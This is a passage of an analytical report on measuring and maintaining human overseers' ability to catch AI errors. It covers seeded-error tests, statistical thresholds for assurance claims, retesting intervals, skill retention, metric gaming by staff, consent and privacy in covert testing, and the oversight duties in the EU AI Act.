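The reliance slope is a useful summary of how much people's agreement with the AI depends on the quality of its advice. Someone who ignores the quality of the advice has a slope of zero, however often they agree with the AI, and someone who always follows correct advice and never follows wrong advice has a slope of 100 points. The framework also covers behaviour that the four measurements leave out, such as how long people take to override the AI and how often they break a rule about referring risky cases to someone else.

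It has no measure of performance in an outage. It measures unaided skill only through people's first decision, which they make knowing that the AI's answer will follow. That doesn't show how well they would work without the AI for a whole day. Many of the measures also can't be calculated if the AI's answer appears as soon as a case opens. Lee suggests collecting examples of the AI's failures for training, whereas seeded errors test whether people notice failures in their ordinary work.

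Most of the measures come from earlier research, but Lee presents no new data and calls the framework "a starting point rather than a finalized standard". Lee recommends a response to each bad result, such as more practice at telling correct from incorrect AI output when the reliance slope is low. The paper doesn't test whether these responses work or whether teams with good scores go on to make fewer harmful mistakes.

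Two of the formulas need changing before anyone uses them. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet has a gap of 0.32. Someone equally accurate who always claims to be certain has a gap of 0.20, so the measure rewards overconfidence. The retention measure uses the size of the change between two sessions but not its direction, so a team that improved by ten points gets the same score as one that declined by ten.

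Lee leaves open what score would make someone ready. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers has to set that level itself.

### From a result to an assurance claim

An assurance claim is a statement that an organisation is prepared to defend with evidence. "Our reviewers catch the AI's errors" is too vague to defend. A usable claim specifies the skill, the lowest acceptable level and the uncertainty. The organisation also decides in advance what it will do if people fall short and when it will test them again.

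An organisation should base the lowest acceptable level on the harm it is willing to risk. The insurer estimates that its AI makes about 20 errors in 2,000 letters a quarter. If it will accept at most eight of them reaching claimants, reviewers have to catch 12 of the 20, or 60%. They would have to catch 80% if the AI made 40 errors, but only 20% if it made ten. The insurer therefore has to recalculate the minimum whenever the AI changes.

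Suppose it applies the 60% minimum to each type of error, and agrees these rules before it looks at any results:

- If the whole 95% confidence interval is above 60%, the current process continues until the next test.
- If the whole interval is below 60%, a second reviewer checks every letter for that type of error until a new test shows that the team has recovered.
- If the interval includes 60%, the data are too thin to decide. The insurer collects results from more seeds, and a second reviewer checks a random third of the letters in the meantime.

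The results are those from the first quarter of seeding.

| Seeds | Caught | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% | Too thin to decide |
| Wrong statements | 27 of 30 (90%) | 74% to 97% | Meets the minimum |
| Omissions | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2% to 40% | Falls short |

The 70% alone doesn't show that the team passed, because with 40 seeds, anything from 18 to 30 catches is compatible with a true rate of 60%. A team with a true rate of 70% would clearly pass such a test only about 20% of the time. With 160 seeds, it would clearly pass about 73% of the time. The insurer should work out these chances before it starts, so that it doesn't commit to a test that even a good team will probably not pass.

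Ten omissions is a very small sample, but it is enough here because the result is so far below the minimum. A team with a true catch rate of 60% would catch one or none of the ten in about one test in 600.

The insurer can now write: "From January to March, reviewers caught 27 of 30 planted wrong statements in AI-drafted letters (90%, 95% interval 74% to 97%). Our minimum is 60%. We will test again next quarter, or sooner if the model changes." It can't make this claim about omissions, so a second reviewer starts checking every letter against a list of required contents. The insurer's estimate of 20 errors a quarter assumed that the team caught 70% of every type of error, so it also has to revise that estimate and then the minimum based on it.

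Unaided tests take people away from their work, so an organisation will want to space them out. They should still be frequent enough that people can't drop below the minimum between tests:

months until the next test = (lower limit of the current score − minimum) / fastest plausible fall per month

The accounting firm's advisers average 74 without the AI, with an interval from 71 to 77. If the firm's minimum is 65 and it allows for a fall of one point a month, it should test again within (71 − 65)/1 = 6 months. One point a month is cautious, since the advisers' scores fell by six points in a year.

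### Which skills an organisation needs to keep

The World Economic Forum article on oversight argues that organisations should formally require regular practice without AI, as airlines do for pilots, instead of leaving it to individuals. It says the important question is whether the person overseeing an AI could still do the job without it. Requiring practice for every task that an AI takes over would be very expensive, and some of it would have little purpose.

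The benefits office decides 200 applications a day with its AI and 90 without it. One practice day a month without the AI would therefore mean 110 fewer decisions each time, or 1,320 fewer a year. If the practice raised manual output from 90 to 120 a day and the AI was down for three days a year, the office would gain 90 decisions. Practice on this scale makes no sense as a way to keep up output. It needs another justification, such as helping staff notice the AI's mistakes or protecting applicants who can't wait three days.

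People have always let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary, and handing over work can free them to get better at something else. Figures in the World Economic Forum article also weaken the case for practice. It reports that experts correctly answer about 65% of the questions in GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and that the leading model of 2026 answers about 94% correctly. The article takes this as a sign that overseers are falling behind, but an expert who practises diligently and gets 65% right may still be unable to tell which 6% of the model's answers are wrong. For such work, an organisation might do better to spend the money for practice on other checks, such as running code or comparing the answer with a trusted database.

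The case for keeping a skill is much stronger when people need it to check the AI. In the experiments with wrong AI output, people with more expertise generally caught more errors. An organisation can look for the same relationship among its own staff by comparing their unaided scores with the share of seeded errors they catch. If people who do better without the AI also catch more errors, practice may be worth the time, though more conscientious people could simply do well on both tests. An 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 people, so most single teams are too small to settle the question this way.

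Emergency skills also deserve protection, even if people rarely use them. The airline pilots in the simulator most needed practice in navigation and diagnosis rather than steering. A second AI supplier reduces the need for manual skill only if its product doesn't depend on the same model or data centre as the first.

A skill can probably lapse safely if the AI does the task reliably, the work can wait or be done another way, and people don't need the skill to notice errors. A tax adviser may no longer need to calculate depreciation by hand, because ordinary software can do it if the AI is down. But the adviser still needs to notice when the AI has treated a client as resident in the wrong country, because every later figure on the return may depend on the country of residence.

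When it isn't clear whether a skill matters, having a few people keep it up is a sensible compromise. If four members of the benefits office stay in practice, they can decide about 24 urgent applications a day in an outage and teach others later. If everybody loses the skill, it is harder to recover because nobody is left to teach it.

### Gaming and false alarms

Once a result affects somebody's pay or reputation, they have a reason to improve the number instead of the work. A manager can raise the hit rate on an error-detection test by planting easier errors. If reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones, raising the share of easy errors from half to three-quarters lifts the hit rate from 65% to 77.5%. Someone outside the team should choose the planted errors, and the mix of difficulty should stay the same from one test to the next.

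Reviewers can also train for the test. Teaching them to recognise wrong payment amounts is useful, but if most seeded errors are wrong amounts, the hit rate will rise even if reviewers get no better at finding other errors. To check for this, the insurer can keep one or two types of error out of training and compare results on those with results on the familiar types. Unaided tests have the same problem, since advisers who have rehearsed last year's questions may score well on similar ones without being able to handle an unusual client.

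The results would become less reliable if managers used them to discipline staff. A reviewer who fears punishment for missing a seed can flag almost everything, warn colleagues about seeds or refuse to take part. A score based on eight seeds a quarter is also mostly luck, so it gives little basis for punishment. Managers should use results from small teams to improve training and workload.

An organisation that tracks many results will see some apparent changes by chance. If it makes the four measurements on five types of task, it has 20 results to compare with last year's. If nothing has changed and the results are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The organisation should choose its main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result before acting on it, unless delay would be dangerous. The insurer's result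 for omissions is hard to attribute to chance. Even if the insurer had examined ten types of error and picked out the worst, a result that poor would come up by chance less than 2% of the time.

### Consent and privacy in covert tests

Only the location of the planted errors has to stay secret, so an employer can ask reviewers to agree beforehand. The employer should explain the purpose, what kinds of data it will collect, who will see the data and what it will not use the data for.

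Employees may not feel able to refuse a manager, so their consent is less free than that of participants in a research study. An employer should therefore discuss the tests with workers' representatives and not rely on signed consent forms alone. It should also check national employment and data protection law, which may limit covert monitoring even when staff have agreed.

Following the same people over time requires linking their results. Someone outside the line of management can hold the list that matches names to codes, and managers can receive only team figures. Lee also recommends aggregating and anonymising records of AI use where privacy is a concern. But in a very small team, an average can still reveal a person's score. If the insurer publishes the average score of its five reviewers, any four who compare their scores can work out the fifth. To reduce this risk, the insurer could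 combine several teams or quarters before publishing.

Inventing the claimant in a letter also protects customers, because nobody's medical or financial details are exposed to extra readers. Past cases can serve the same purpose once someone has removed any details that identify the customer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

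People who know about the bias can still be swayed by it, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed. Article 14 contains no test, measure or minimum level of performance that would reveal such a problem. A provider also has little control over how many cases an overseer must handle in a day, because that depends on the organisation using the system.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 does not explain how to establish competence or whether to check it again later. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams often point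 to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but unaided scores and seeded-error results would be much better evidence that those people can do the job.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities do not get this exemption but have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also weakened a separate duty, so organisations have to support the development of AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it.

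Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires any of the four measurements, and more detailed official rules have yet to be published. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write voluntary standards for high-risk systems by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave guidance on meeting the requirements for later.

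Spain's AI supervisory agency already recommends something close to a seeded-error test. Its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) advises providers to build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The organisation using the system would turn it on before launch and during training to see whether staff notice the errors. In one example, a system that helps award public aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to reject it and enter the right one.

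AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live work could become a real one. But staff in a test know that nobody will receive the result, and tests usually contain more errors than ordinary work. A good score before launch is also weak evidence of how carefully the same people will check a year later. An organisation could follow AESIA's advice and still repeat the test every few months, with mostly sound cases and newly written errors.

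For airport screeners, EU rules already go further by setting a threshold for scores on projected images.
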